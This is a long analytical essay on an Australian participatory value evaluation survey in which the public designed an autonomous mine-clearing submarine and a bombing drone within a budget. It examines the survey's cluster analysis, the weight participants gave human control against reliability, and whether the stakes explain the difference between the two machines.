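Averages can hide opposing groups. If half the participants always chose a human operator and half never did, the average would be the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. The researchers therefore used latent class cluster analysis, which sorts participants into groups with similar patterns of choice. The groups are called "latent" because researchers infer them from the choices rather than observing them directly.

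The model assumes that each person belongs to one class, and that each class has its own probability of making each choice. The probability of a person's full set of choices is then:

`P(y) = Σ_c P(c) × Π_j P(y_j | c)`

Here *y* is a person's full set of choices, P(*c*) is the probability of belonging to class *c*, and P(*y_j* | *c*) is the probability that a member of that class makes the person's choice on feature *j*. For each class, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices together (Π) and then by the class probability. It adds the results for all the classes (Σ) to get the probability of *y*.

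Suppose 60% of people belong to a "technical" class, whose members have a 10% chance of choosing an operator and a 50% chance of choosing video. The other 40% belong to a "cautious" class, whose members have an 80% chance of choosing an operator and a 50% chance of choosing video. The probability that a random person chooses both features is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19. The probability that someone who chose both belongs to the cautious class is 0.16 / 0.19, or about 84%.

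The computer works backwards from the actual choices to find the class sizes and probabilities that best fit them. The researchers also let the probability of belonging to a class depend on characteristics such as age, education and opinion of autonomous systems.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if choices within a class are independent. A fixed budget makes independence doubtful, because money spent on one feature is not available for another. Some of the clusters may therefore reflect which features people could afford together, as well as what they valued.

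The researchers also had to decide how many classes to use. Adding a class nearly always improves the fit, but eventually the model starts to describe accidents of the sample. They compared models using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

`BIC = −2 × LL + k × ln(N)`

LL is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, *k* is the number of estimated quantities, and *N* is the number of people. The model with the lowest BIC is best.

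| Number of clusters | BIC, submarine | BIC, drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,571 | not reported |
| 2 | 15,212 | 15,166 |
| 3 | 15,017 | **15,143** |
| 4 | **14,833** | 15,268 |
| 5 | 14,899 | 15,427 |
| 6 | 14,961 | 15,540 |

For the submarine, going from four clusters to five improved the fit term by 229 points but added 39 quantities to estimate, which raised the penalty by 295 points, so four clusters were better. For the drone, three clusters were best, but they beat two by only 23 points. The division into three drone groups is therefore less clear-cut than the division into four submarine groups. The models' estimated error rates for assigning participants to groups support this, at about 6% for the drone and 1% for the submarine.

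The published figures also imply that *N* was 1,925, so the cluster analysis seems to have left out 55 of the 1,980 participants, which is too few to matter much.

### Criticism of PVE

The obvious worry about PVE is that its results depend on which options are offered and at what prices. The consultancies Ecorys and Movares examined the method for the Dutch infrastructure ministry in *PWE en het MIRT-proces* (2024). They conclude that PVE measures how people value an option relative to the alternatives offered, and that the answer depends on the context. Defenders can reply that governments also choose from limited options at given prices. Boxebeld and colleagues add that seeing all the options together lets people consider how well they combine. This defence is good when a ministry is choosing between real projects with estimated costs, but less convincing for an imaginary drone, because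 the researchers could reasonably have offered other features or set other prices.

PVE may also be too difficult for some people. Participants see every option at once, which Boxebeld and colleagues expect to be more demanding than a series of simple choices, though perhaps less boring. Nobody had tested whether it was more demanding when they wrote in 2023. Populytics, in its own handbook, cited by Ecorys and Movares, includes technical questions among those unsuitable for PVE. One Australian participant told the researchers not to ask "every day average people such technical and calculated questions".

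The Australian survey was mainly about priorities, so participants didn't need to know how sonar works to decide whether better sensors mattered more than a human's permission. Feedback was generally positive, and some participants particularly liked having to compromise. But it came from people who had finished the survey, and those who found it too hard may have given up. The researchers also acknowledge that the format may not have suited blind people, and that they tried and failed to discuss it with neurodivergent and Indigenous people.

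Participants may also give costs little weight. In *How to build a campfire?* (2026), 635 people completed a PVE about changing how homes are heated. They first divided 45 points among nine statements according to what mattered to them, then chose between solutions. Those who had given the most points to low costs still generally chose individual heating solutions, which cost more. Their written answers suggest that ideals such as freedom of choice outweighed the expense. This supports the case for making people choose between concrete options, since a list of priorities alone would have been misleading. It also suggests that showing people a price may not affect their decision. The Australian budget was stricter because participants could not exceed it, whatever their ideals.

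Mouter and colleagues argue that PVE may reduce hypothetical bias because participants can believe that a government will use their advice. That belief was plausible for the Dutch dikes but is less plausible for the Australian study, since no government had promised to build the machines that participants designed.

Ecorys and Movares describe PVE as still in its infancy and recommend two checks. A second team could reanalyse the data from an existing survey to see whether it reaches the same results. Two organisations could also each survey half of the same group of citizens and compare their findings. The first check would require the researchers' cooperation in the case of the Australian study, because the data are available only on request.

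## What people chose for the submarine and for the drone

When asked directly, before they designed anything, 54% of participants in the Australian study supported developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target, 33% did not, and 13% did not know.

The 33% is made up of the quarter of all participants who opposed the technologies unless they were better than humans at detecting and striking targets, and the 8% who opposed them even if they were better. By their own account, about three-quarters of the opponents would drop their objection if the machines outperformed humans at these tasks.

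The question was vague, so the split is only approximate. "Better at striking targets" could mean fewer dead civilians to one person and more destroyed tanks to another. Supporters could not attach conditions to their answers, although many probably assumed that the machines would work. Still, only a third of participants opposed military uses of autonomy when asked directly. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that the engineers, lawyers and ethicists who helped plan the survey had expected the public to resist such uses.

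### The submarine

On the slider for human-assisted decision making, 31% of participants left the submarine at its default, fully autonomous setting. Another 61% moved the slider one step, so the submarine would need permission when it was less than 99% certain. 6% required permission every time, and 1% added hourly monitoring.

Suppose the submarine classifies 100 objects as mines and is at least 99% sure about 80 of them. At the leftmost setting, an operator doesn't have to decide on any of the 100. One step to the right, an operator has to decide on the other 20. Two steps to the right, the operator has to decide on all 100.

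About two-thirds of participants (68%) added some human control, but 92% let the submarine blow up the 80 objects it had identified with high confidence without human approval.

The effect of the first step also depends on what the default submarine does with the 20 doubtful objects. If it would have detonated them, the operator is a check on the machine. If it would have left them alone, the operator mainly helps it clear more mines. Participants could have chosen the same setting for either purpose.

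| Feature | No increase | One step | Two or three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-assisted decision making | 31% | 61% | 7% |
| Sonar sensors | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Australian supply chain | 24% | 51% | 25% |

As Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out, participants increased human control least often, but the gap is not large: 68% increased it, compared with 76% for the supply chain and 78% for sensors. The gap is wider beyond the first step of the slider. Only 7% of participants went that far for human control, compared with 22% to 25% for the supply chain and sensors. On average, participants moved the control slider about 25% of the way to the right, the battery slider 32%, and the sensor and supply sliders 35% each.

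The steps are hard to compare, though, because a second step on the sensor slider adds more of the same equipment, while a second step on the control slider turns a submarine that sometimes asks for permission into one that can never act alone. Participants may have thought the first control step was enough, or they may have wanted the second and been unable to afford it. Their choices are good evidence that few people would pay, at the study's prices, for an operator to approve every detonation, but weak evidence that people value sensors or batteries more than human control in general.

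### Four groups of submarine designers

The cluster analysis sorted participants with similar designs into four groups. The table uses informal names for these groups. A value of 0% means that everyone left a slider at the far left, and 100% means that everyone moved it to the far right. Each step on the slider is 33%.

| | A bit of everything | Batteries first | Operator first | No changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
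| **Share of participants** | 69% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| Human control | 27% | 8% | 71% | 2% |
| Batteries | 30% | 69% | 16% | 1% |
| Sensors | 40% | 38% | 17% | 3% |
| Australian supply chain | 43% | 28% | 18% | 1% |
| Supported autonomous systems | 55% | 65% | 33% | 44% |
| Opposed them | 33% | 24% | 54% | 33% |
| Did not know | 11% | 11% | 13% | 23% |

Most people moved every slider by about one step. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this to mean that participants considered all four values somewhat important. But people with no strong view about any of the values might also move the sliders this way.

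The "batteries first" group moved the battery slider about two steps on average and added almost no human control. The "operator first" group did roughly the opposite, and typically required permission for every detonation. More than half of this group opposed autonomous systems, but a third supported them and evidently saw no contradiction between building an autonomous submarine and having a person approve its detonations.

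The researchers suggest that people who changed nothing had trouble with the sliders, were not interested in the options or did not take the survey seriously. The large share of "don't know" answers in this group fits any of these explanations. Opposition was no higher in this group than in the whole sample, which counts against the idea that some people refused to improve a machine they disliked.

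Nearly everyone in the "no changes" group left the submarine fully autonomous, so they account for 8 or 9 percentage points of the 31% who did so overall. Excluding this group, the share would be about a quarter.

The researchers tested whether eight characteristics predicted which group a person belonged to. Only opinion of autonomous systems and whether the person would support a son or daughter joining the military were statistically significant predictors. Age, gender, education, region, views on defence spending and how safe people felt were not.

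Even people's opinions of autonomous systems were a poor predictor of what they would design. Opponents were more likely than supporters to insist on human control, but the great majority did not. The group sizes and opinions in the table imply that about 13% of opponents put the operator first, compared with about 5% of supporters. Almost as many opponents, about 11%, put batteries first, and about 68% were in the "bit of everything" group.

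The survey did not let anyone reject the submarine, so opponents could only improve it or leave it as it was. Most opponents had also said they would accept machines that were better than humans, which gave them a reason to spend money on improving it. The published clusters combine these opponents with the 8% who opposed even superior machines, so they don't show whether the two groups chose differently.

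### The drone

The default drone already hit its intended target in 98% of cases. Participants spread their choices across all seven of the features on offer.

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Spare battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Adapter clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
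| Swarm mode | 10% |

The budget was so tight that no feature won a majority. The shares add up to 193%, so participants bought an average of 1.9 features each. If they had picked that many at random, each of the seven features would have received about 28%. Human-assisted decision making received 28%, so it was neither especially popular nor unpopular, though this comparison ignores the features' prices.

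In the American polls of 2026, by contrast, large majorities favoured a human role in lethal decisions. Differences in country, year and wording could explain some of the gap. The budget could also explain some of it, since poll respondents did not have to give anything up. Someone who sincerely wants a human operator could still rank it third when choosing within a budget.

The popularity of emergency communication on the drone menu is also hard to interpret, because participants had different uses in mind. One thought it essential in case of "friendly fire", an accidental attack on one's own side. Others were thinking of bushfires and remote areas without phone reception, where a drone might help residents stay in touch. Someone else chose the swarm mode because several drones could help after a natural disaster. Some people were apparently designing a drone for rescue work, even though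 it carried bombs, so their spending is weak evidence of how they would trade human control against reliability in a weapon.

### Three groups of drone designers

For the drone, the analysis produced three groups. The percentages for the features are the shares of each group that bought them.

| | No operator | Emergency communication | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of participants** | 58% | 23% | 19% |
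| Human-assisted decision making | 0% | 42% | 99% |
| Emergency communication | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Video recordings | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Spare battery power | 45% | 0% | 29% |
| Geographical restriction | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Seed-spreading clasp | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Supported autonomous systems | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| Opposed them | 30% | 36% | 42% |

The groups reproduce the overall share of people who chose human assistance. The researchers give two slightly different figures for the emergency communication group, 42% in their table and 44% in their text. Using the second:

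`0.58 × 0% + 0.23 × 44% + 0.19 × 99% ≈ 29%`

Using 42% gives about 28%, the share reported for the whole sample. The calculation shows that everyone who bought human assistance belongs to one of the two smaller groups. About a third of these buyers also bought emergency communication.

The two smaller groups differ more in the features they bought than in their support for autonomous systems, which was 49% in one and 46% in the other. Shares of exactly 0% and 100% are unusual for a difference of opinion, but could easily arise if certain pairs of features were too expensive to buy together. One sign of a real difference in outlook is that how safe people felt helped to predict their group for the drone. In the emergency communication group, 32% felt unsafe or very unsafe, compared with 25% of the "no operator" group and 23% of the operator group.

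Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe people who chose no operator as "technology centred", and those who chose one as preferring solutions that involve people as well as equipment. As evidence, they cite the operator group's second choice, which was video (38%), ahead of batteries (29%), while the "no operator" group slightly preferred batteries (45%) to video (42%).

The evidence for this contrast is thin. People without an operator bought video slightly more often than people with one, so a liking for video does not distinguish the two groups. People with an operator bought fewer batteries, but they had already spent part of their budget on the operator. People's written explanations support the contrast better, since buyers of human assistance often said they distrusted autonomous systems or technology in general.

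As with the submarine, direct opposition only weakly predicted the design people chose. About half of opponents were in the group that bought no human assistance. If opponents and supporters within the same group made similar choices, as the cluster model assumes, about 34% of opponents bought human assistance for the drone, compared with 25% of supporters.

### The reasons people gave

Many participants who spent their money on batteries and sensors trusted the submarine if it worked well. One wrote that autonomous operation was fine "as long as the device is reliable and sensitive", and probably preferable. Another had paid for "better sensitivity and reliability, so it doesn't need personal input". These participants saw reliability as a substitute for human control, since an operator has little to do if the machine is good enough. Their comments are the study's most direct evidence that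 some people trade one for the other, because the participants describe the trade themselves.

Those who moved the control slider part of the way mostly worried about mistakes and malfunctions, and wanted someone who could override the machine. One person trusted the machines but wanted a human as protection against hackers. Some people wanted human control because they thought an algorithm would never be smarter than a person. A few wanted it because they feared AI might become too smart and "rise against us", like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

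The people who pushed the control slider all the way to the right wrote the most forceful explanations, one of them entirely in capitals. They feared that autonomous systems would get out of control or take over the world. Better accuracy would probably not reassure them, since it could make a machine that had escaped human control more dangerous. But only 1% of participants, or about 20 people, chose this setting, so fear of a machine takeover seems to have driven few of the choices in this survey.

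For the drone, the main worry was that it would attack the wrong target. One participant wanted human assistance so that the drone would not bomb innocent people, and another wanted to be sure that the supposed attackers were not "a party boat or something". Both chose human assistance so that the drone would make fewer mistakes, which is much the same reason that others chose sensors for the submarine.

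Participants often wanted to get the machine back, a concern the researchers had not included among the values on the menu. They wanted spare batteries so that the submarine could return to base, where the navy could reuse it and an enemy could not capture it. One pointed out that a submarine with a single battery loses a day of searching whenever it has to recharge. Participants who bought batteries for the drone similarly argued that an expensive aircraft should come home, and that a planned attack should not fail because of a flat battery.

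Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that people who bought batteries and sensors for the submarine believed these could prevent accidental harm to humans. The comments the researchers quote do not support this very well. Most are about finishing the mission, protecting the craft and saving time. A few mention detecting mines well and exploding them safely, which could include keeping people nearby safe. It seems more likely that many of these participants were not thinking about harm to people when they designed the submarine.

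Self-reliance had little to do with either control or reliability. Participants who chose more Australian parts mentioned local jobs, the risk that other customers would outbid Australia, and how easily an enemy could cut off an island's supplies. Some did not trust Australia's partners, and one warned that today's friend "might be tomorrow's enemy". Those who distrusted the partners could not choose quite what they wanted, because the slider raised the share of parts from Australia *and its allies*.

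The researchers connect these answers with the "tyranny of distance", a phrase for the insecurity that Australians have felt about living so far from Britain. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a year before the survey may also have influenced the answers, since a few participants mentioned the war or feared an invasion by Russia or China. The same menu might produce different shares elsewhere. In a country with close neighbours and a large arms industry, for example, people might have spent less on domestic parts and more on operators or batteries.

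### What the features meant to participants

The researchers had assigned one or more values to each feature, but participants often bought a feature for a different reason. For example, the researchers included video recordings to serve accountability and accuracy, but many participants bought them to verify what the drone had hit, settle factual disputes or help engineers improve the drone.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as accountability. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues state that participants rarely mentioned it as a reason for choosing video. But they quote one buyer who called recordings "important for accountability, especially potential war crimes", and another who wanted proof that "we" were not committing such crimes. The second buyer did not use the word "accountability", but checking whether one's own forces have broken the law is surely part of it.

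People who chose video also disagreed about whether a drone that makes mistakes should be used. Some accepted that it would make mistakes and wanted footage to help reduce them. Others thought mistakes disqualified it, and wanted a record in case it was used anyway. Engineers can improve a drone with footage that never leaves the air force, but holding anyone accountable requires giving the footage to someone with the power to investigate and punish, such as a court or an independent inspector. An armed force that kept every recording secret would therefore satisfy only the first group.

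The researchers and participants also differed on human-assisted decision making. The researchers had treated human control as valuable in itself, rather like personal autonomy, but participants mostly described it as a means to an end, usually preventing mistakes and sometimes making sure that someone was accountable. Hardly any of the participants quoted argued that a machine should not make such decisions even if it makes them well.

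A buyer's reason for wanting a human operator determines what would satisfy them. Suppose the drone aims two of its 100 strikes at the wrong target and the operator catches neither. Someone who wants fewer mistakes would consider the operator a waste of money, but someone who thinks a person should always make the decision to kill would still want one.

The researchers found that few participants disagreed with how the menus translated values into features, so these differences do not mean that people objected to the menus. But the shares alone are a poor guide to people's values, because the 40% who chose video include both those who wanted to catch war criminals and those who wanted a better drone.

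### Do zones and recordings count as human control?

Australia's broad view of human control would also include the geographical restriction and the recordings. On that view, more than 28% of people chose human control for the drone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead grouped the restriction with batteries as a technical solution.

There is a good case for counting the geographical restriction as human control, because a person decides in advance where the drone may operate and the drone cannot go elsewhere. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes three types of control: control over the weapon's own settings, such as the types of target it may attack; control over the environment in which armed forces use it; and human supervision. A geographical restriction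 belongs to the second type, and supervision by an operator belongs to the third.

Other bodies take a similar view. Under the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS), states should ensure human judgement and control partly by limiting a weapon's geographical scope and keeping it within "a defined perimeter". The ICRC (2022) also recommends limiting where and for how long armed forces use these weapons, partly to enable human judgement about a specific attack. But it asks for effective human supervision as well, and does not treat a restricted zone as a substitute.

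The UN draft is not law. The expert group adopted a final text in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But in November governments agreed only to hold more talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether any future measures would be binding. The draft is useful here mainly as evidence of what diplomats mean by control.

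Recordings are a harder case. The December draft does not list them among its measures for human control, but it separately requires states to have effective ways of investigating incidents, and video would help with that. An earlier version also required that a weapon's effects be "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for restoring that wording, and Article 36 (2025) counts traceability among the core elements of meaningful control. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, lists accountability, control of the context and the ability to intervene among the key elements.

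For the bombing drone, the experts who helped to plan the Australian survey named control, accountability and traceability as separate values. Their practical suggestions included logging the drone's decisions and designating a person to answer for the outcome. They also saw a tension between keeping a human in the loop and responding quickly, but attributed it mainly to distrust of autonomous systems rather than to technical limits.

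A camera cannot stop a bomb, so a recording probably contributes to control only if someone reviews it and has the authority to correct the drone, ground it or discipline the people who sent it. A geographical restriction, by contrast, limits every flight without further human attention.

The published groups can be used to estimate how much the definition matters. Of all participants, 28% bought human assistance and 26% bought the geographical restriction, but some bought both, so the two figures cannot be added. In the "no operator" group, 30% bought the restriction and nobody bought human assistance, so there is no overlap. In the operator group, almost everyone already had human assistance. The overlap is unknown only in the emergency communication group. Across all the groups, between 46% and 50% of participants bought at least one of the two features.

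| What counts as human control of the drone | Share who bought at least one form |
|---|---|
| Human-assisted decision making only | 28% |
| Human assistance or geographical restriction | 46–50% |
| Human assistance, restriction or video recordings | 53–82% |

The middle row is the most defensible measure of how many people traded reliability for control over what the drone does. By that measure, about half of participants chose some human control of a drone that drops bombs. The 28% is the share who wanted a person involved in the decision itself.

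The meaning of even the middle row depends on why people bought the restriction, and the researchers quote nobody who explains that choice. Some may have wanted to keep bombs away from towns. Others may have wanted to avoid losing the drone over enemy territory, or may have had money left for one more feature. The table also doesn't count people who wanted an operator or a restriction but could not fit it into the budget.

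Some of the 28% may care less about human control than their choice suggests. A person who chose human assistance only to keep the drone from bombing a party boat might have preferred software that could recognise one, if that had been an option.

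## Whether the stakes explain the difference between the two machines

Participants in the Australian study often wrote that a drone carrying bombs needed a human in the loop because it could kill innocent people, and that a submarine deep under water had less need for one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that people accept less human control when the risk to humans is lower. This explanation is plausible, but the participants' designs don't show whether it is correct.

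### What the stakes consist of

The stakes, meaning the harm that a wrong decision could do, differ between the two machines in at least four ways.

| Part of the stakes | Submarine | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Destroys mines | Drops bombs that can kill |
| People nearby | Perhaps a diver | Possibly the residents of a town |
| Number of possible victims | One or two | Everyone in a building or on a boat |
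| Reversibility | The navy can replace a charge wasted on a rock | Nobody can undo a death |

Lethality and risk to bystanders usually go together, but not always. A drone that bombs an unstaffed radar station in a desert is a lethal weapon with nobody nearby. A submarine that clears mines from a busy harbour is not meant to hurt anyone, but swimmers may be close to the blast. Someone who cares mainly about lethality would want more human control over the drone, while someone who cares mainly about bystanders would want more over the submarine.

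Some harm is to places rather than people. In an interview with UNSW Canberra (2023), Boshuijzen-van Burken mentions mosques, churches and land sacred to Indigenous people, and asks how a drone could detect that it was flying over such a place.

High stakes do not imply a high chance of error. A drone that errs one time in a thousand over a city is very reliable, but any one of its errors could kill a family.

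The submarine's stakes also depend on which mistake it makes. If it blows up a rock, it wastes a charge and might injure a diver. If it fails to detect a mine, a ship may hit the mine later and dozens of sailors could die. An operator who approves detonations can prevent the first mistake but not the second, which better sonar might prevent. A participant who took the stakes very seriously could therefore have chosen better sensors for the submarine and an operator for the drone.

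### What participants wrote

One participant argued that because the drone would carry bombs "over areas where people live, you must have a human in the loop". Another thought it was "not that big of an issue if the submarine makes the wrong decision" so deep under water.

The remark about the submarine is the clearer evidence that stakes matter. Its writer assumes the machine has made a mistake and considers what would follow, so the concern doesn't depend on how likely a mistake is. The remark about the drone is harder to classify because it combines lethality (bombs), people nearby (residents) and a worry about error (killing the innocent).

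Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that participants gave similar reasons for opposite choices, citing the machine's task and surroundings to justify more human control over the drone and less over the submarine. Because participants wrote in their own words, they are more likely to have had the danger to people in mind than if they had ticked it on a list.

But people may have chosen first and looked for a reason afterwards. The same people also may not have made both points. Those who worried about bombs over towns may have wanted an operator for both machines, and those who were relaxed about the submarine may have been as relaxed about the drone.

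According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the 17 people who helped plan the survey suggested a human in the loop for the bombing drone and the mine vessel, but not for a drone that plants trees. This fits the idea that people want more human control over more dangerous machines. It also means the group put the submarine in the same category as the bomber. The researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from one session with so few people.

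### Which machine got more human control?

The researchers chose one offensive and one defensive machine partly to see whether people would make different trade-offs for them. If higher stakes make people want more human control, they should have wanted more of it for the drone than for the submarine. Whether they did depends on the measure used.

| Way of counting | Submarine | Drone |
|---|---|---|
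| Added any human-assisted decision making | 69% | 28% |
| Required permission for every action | 7% | 28%, if the drone's operator approves every strike |
| Human control, compared with the average for all other features | 25% against 34% | 28% against 28% |
| Human control, compared with the average for other features except the seed clasp and swarm mode | 25% against 34% | 28% against 34% |

The share of respondents who added any human assistance was 69% for the submarine, more than twice the share for the drone. By that measure, the result is the opposite of what the stakes explanation predicts. But most of the 69% moved the slider only one step, which still let the submarine act alone whenever it was at least 99% certain.

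If human control means only permission for every action, it may have had four times as much support for the drone as for the submarine. That depends on the operator's role, because "human-assisted decision making" could describe a person who approves every strike or one whom the drone consults only in uncertain cases. If the drone's operator had only the smaller role, the fair comparison would be with the submarine's 69%, and support would again be higher for the submarine.

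The two lower rows compare human control with the other features on the same menu. The percentages show how far people moved the sliders on average for the submarine, and the share who bought each feature for the drone. Human control was less popular than the submarine's other features and about as popular as the drone's, as one would expect if the stakes mattered. But the drone's average includes two features that few people wanted, a seed-spreading clasp and a swarm mode. Without them, human control trails the drone's other features by 6 points, not much less than the 9 points for the submarine.

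### Did the same people want control over both?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that 23% of the people who left the submarine fully autonomous chose human assistance for the drone.

The rate among everyone else follows from the other shares. People who left the submarine autonomous made up 31% of participants, so those who also bought human assistance for the drone made up 0.31 × 0.23, or about 7%. Since 28% of all participants bought it, the remaining 21% must have come from the 69% who had added some control to the submarine:

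`(0.28 − 0.31 × 0.23) / 0.69 ≈ 0.30`

So about 30% of the people who added control to the submarine also bought it for the drone. The same arithmetic fills in the whole table, as shares of all participants:

| | Bought human assistance for the drone | Did not buy it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the submarine autonomous | 7% | 24% | 31% |
| Added some control to the submarine | 21% | 48% | 69% |
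| Total | 28% | 72% | 100% |

A person's choice about the submarine is a poor predictor of their choice about the drone. If a stable attitude to human control had decided both choices, the rates of 23% and 30% would have been much further apart.

Even the seven-point gap may not reflect a difference in attitude. It is probably too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it could come from the 8% or 9% of participants who moved none of the submarine's sliders, perhaps because they weren't interested. If none of them chose human assistance for the drone either, then about 32% of the other people who left the submarine autonomous did choose it, slightly more than among those who added human control to the submarine.

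The stakes explanation best fits the 7% who let the submarine act alone but wanted a human for the drone. Some of the 21% who added control to both machines may also have wanted more for the drone. But 48% of participants added some human control to the submarine and none to the drone. It is hard to believe that nearly half of Australians think a minesweeper needs more supervision than a drone that drops bombs. Differences between the two tasks more likely explain this choice.

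### How the two tasks differed

The two tasks differed in context, format and options, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these differences made a value more popular in one task than in the other. They therefore base their comparison of the machines mainly on the written explanations.

The format probably mattered a lot. Someone who wanted a little control over both machines could get it only for the submarine, because the drone's features were all or nothing.

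The options also differed, with only batteries and human assistance offered for both machines. For the drone, people worried about the bombs could choose a geographical restriction or video recordings instead of an operator, but the submarine options included no such alternatives.

The menus also differed in size and prices. Human assistance competed with three other options on the submarine menu and six on the drone menu. It may also have used up a larger share of the drone budget than the first step of the control slider did of the submarine budget. If so, a person who valued control equally for both machines might well buy it for the submarine and skip it for the drone.

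The order and length of the tasks may also have affected people's answers. According to a recruitment page for the survey, *autonomous systems study*, volunteers would spend ten minutes on the submarine and then five on the drone. By the second task, people might have been tired or felt that they had already shown enough support for human control.

Finally, the machines may not have been equally likely to make a mistake. The drone had missed its intended target in 2% of cases. The submarine acted alone only when its confidence was at least 99%, so if that figure was accurate, at most 1% of those detonations would be wrong. People who wanted more control over the drone could have been responding to its higher error rate.

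These differences, except the error rates and perhaps the order, would tend to raise the share choosing human control for the submarine or lower it for the drone. The 69% and 28% are therefore poor evidence against the stakes explanation, because differences between the tasks may obscure a real effect. They don't support the explanation either, and the evidence for it comes mainly from what participants wrote.

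### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose that people do want more human control when more lives are at risk. It might seem to follow that they value human control over life-and-death decisions for its own sake. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why this doesn't follow. A human check is worth having when

`r × p × L > c`

Here *p* is the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *L* is the harm a wrong decision would do, *r* is the share of wrong decisions the human would catch, and *c* is the cost of the check.

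Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human catches half of all errors and that each check counts as 1 unit of harm. A wrong detonation by the submarine does 20 units of harm on average, mostly in wasted equipment, with a small chance of hurting a diver. A wrong strike by the drone does 1,000 units of harm over a town but 20 over a desert.

| Situation | Chance of error (*p*) | Harm (*L*) | Harm prevented per check (*r* × *p* × *L*) | Worth 1 unit? |
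|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, average object | 2% | 20 | 0.2 | No |
| Submarine, doubtful object | 20% | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Drone over a desert | 2% | 20 | 0.2 | No |
| Drone over a town | 2% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| More accurate drone over a town | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | No |

A person who reasoned this way would want an operator for the drone over the town but not for the same drone over the desert, although its error rate is 2% in both places. They would want control more when the stakes are higher, but only as a way to prevent harm. If the drone became accurate enough, they would no longer want the operator.

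The model can also explain why the most popular submarine setting was the one that required permission only when the machine was less than 99% certain. When little is at stake, checking every object wastes money, but checking the doubtful ones may still be worthwhile.

Someone who does value human control for its own sake would add another term, *v*, for the worth of having a person decide:

`r × p × L + v > c`

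If *v* is larger for decisions to kill than for decisions to blow up mines, this person will also want more control over the drone. The two kinds of people would make the same choices in the survey, so researchers could not distinguish them even if the stakes had a clear effect.

Both versions of the model leave out the human's own mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a fuller rule for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect faults. It includes how often each would miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, how common faults are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth.

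For the submarine, a false alarm would be an operator refusing permission to detonate a real mine. Suppose the operator does this in 5% of the cases where the submarine is right, and a mine left in place does 200 units of harm on average, because it may sink a ship. If the submarine is right 98% of the time, the operator would cause 0.05 × 0.98 × 200 = 9.8 units of harm per decision and prevent only 0.2. High stakes are a practical reason for human control only if the human improves the decision.

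People do not always reason like this. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked students at a German university to imagine running a business and to choose between an algorithm and human experts. Each student saw one of six services. Mistakes could have grave consequences in three of them: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

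In every case, the students knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the humans 60%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them 40 cents on average. Filiz and colleagues found that students chose the humans more often as the consequences became more serious.

Under the expected-harm model, people should do the opposite, since greater harm is a stronger reason to pick whichever option fails less. The students may not have believed that doctors were worse than software at reading scans, or they may have felt that a person should handle grave matters regardless. If some Australians also felt that way, they wanted the drone to have an operator partly for reasons other than reducing errors. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Australian operator assisted the machine instead of replacing it.

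### An experiment that would isolate the stakes

Filiz and colleagues kept the odds and format the same across their six services, which the Australian study did not do. But driving differs from choosing recipes in many ways besides how serious a mistake would be.

Other surveys that compare different uses of AI have the same problem. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked Swiss adults about seven kinds of decision, using the same four levels of human control for each, from a human deciding alone to AI deciding alone. This avoids the mismatch between sliders and take-it-or-leave-it features. They note that earlier research linked more consequential decisions to lower acceptance of AI, and that acceptance tends to be among the lowest in medicine.

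Their results also show that the demand for human control can change even when the stakes stay the same. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% in early 2022 to 26% in the summer of 2023, and ChatGPT was released between those dates. Researchers testing the effect of stakes should therefore question all their participants at the same time.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries on how people want AI regulated in the workplace, policing and warfare. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and personally consequential. Those perceptions combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be, so the result cannot separate the effects of the two.

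Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future studies use the same format for different technologies, or different formats for the same technology. Either would help, but a submarine and a drone would still differ in both lethality and surroundings.

A cleaner experiment would have every participant design the same bombing drone, with the same menu, prices, budget and 98% accuracy. A computer would randomly assign half to read that the drone will operate over uninhabited land, and half to read that it will operate over land where 20,000 people live. If the share who bought an operator differed between the groups by more than chance could produce, the civilians' presence would be the cause. With 1,000 people in each group and about 28% choosing an operator, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four percentage points.

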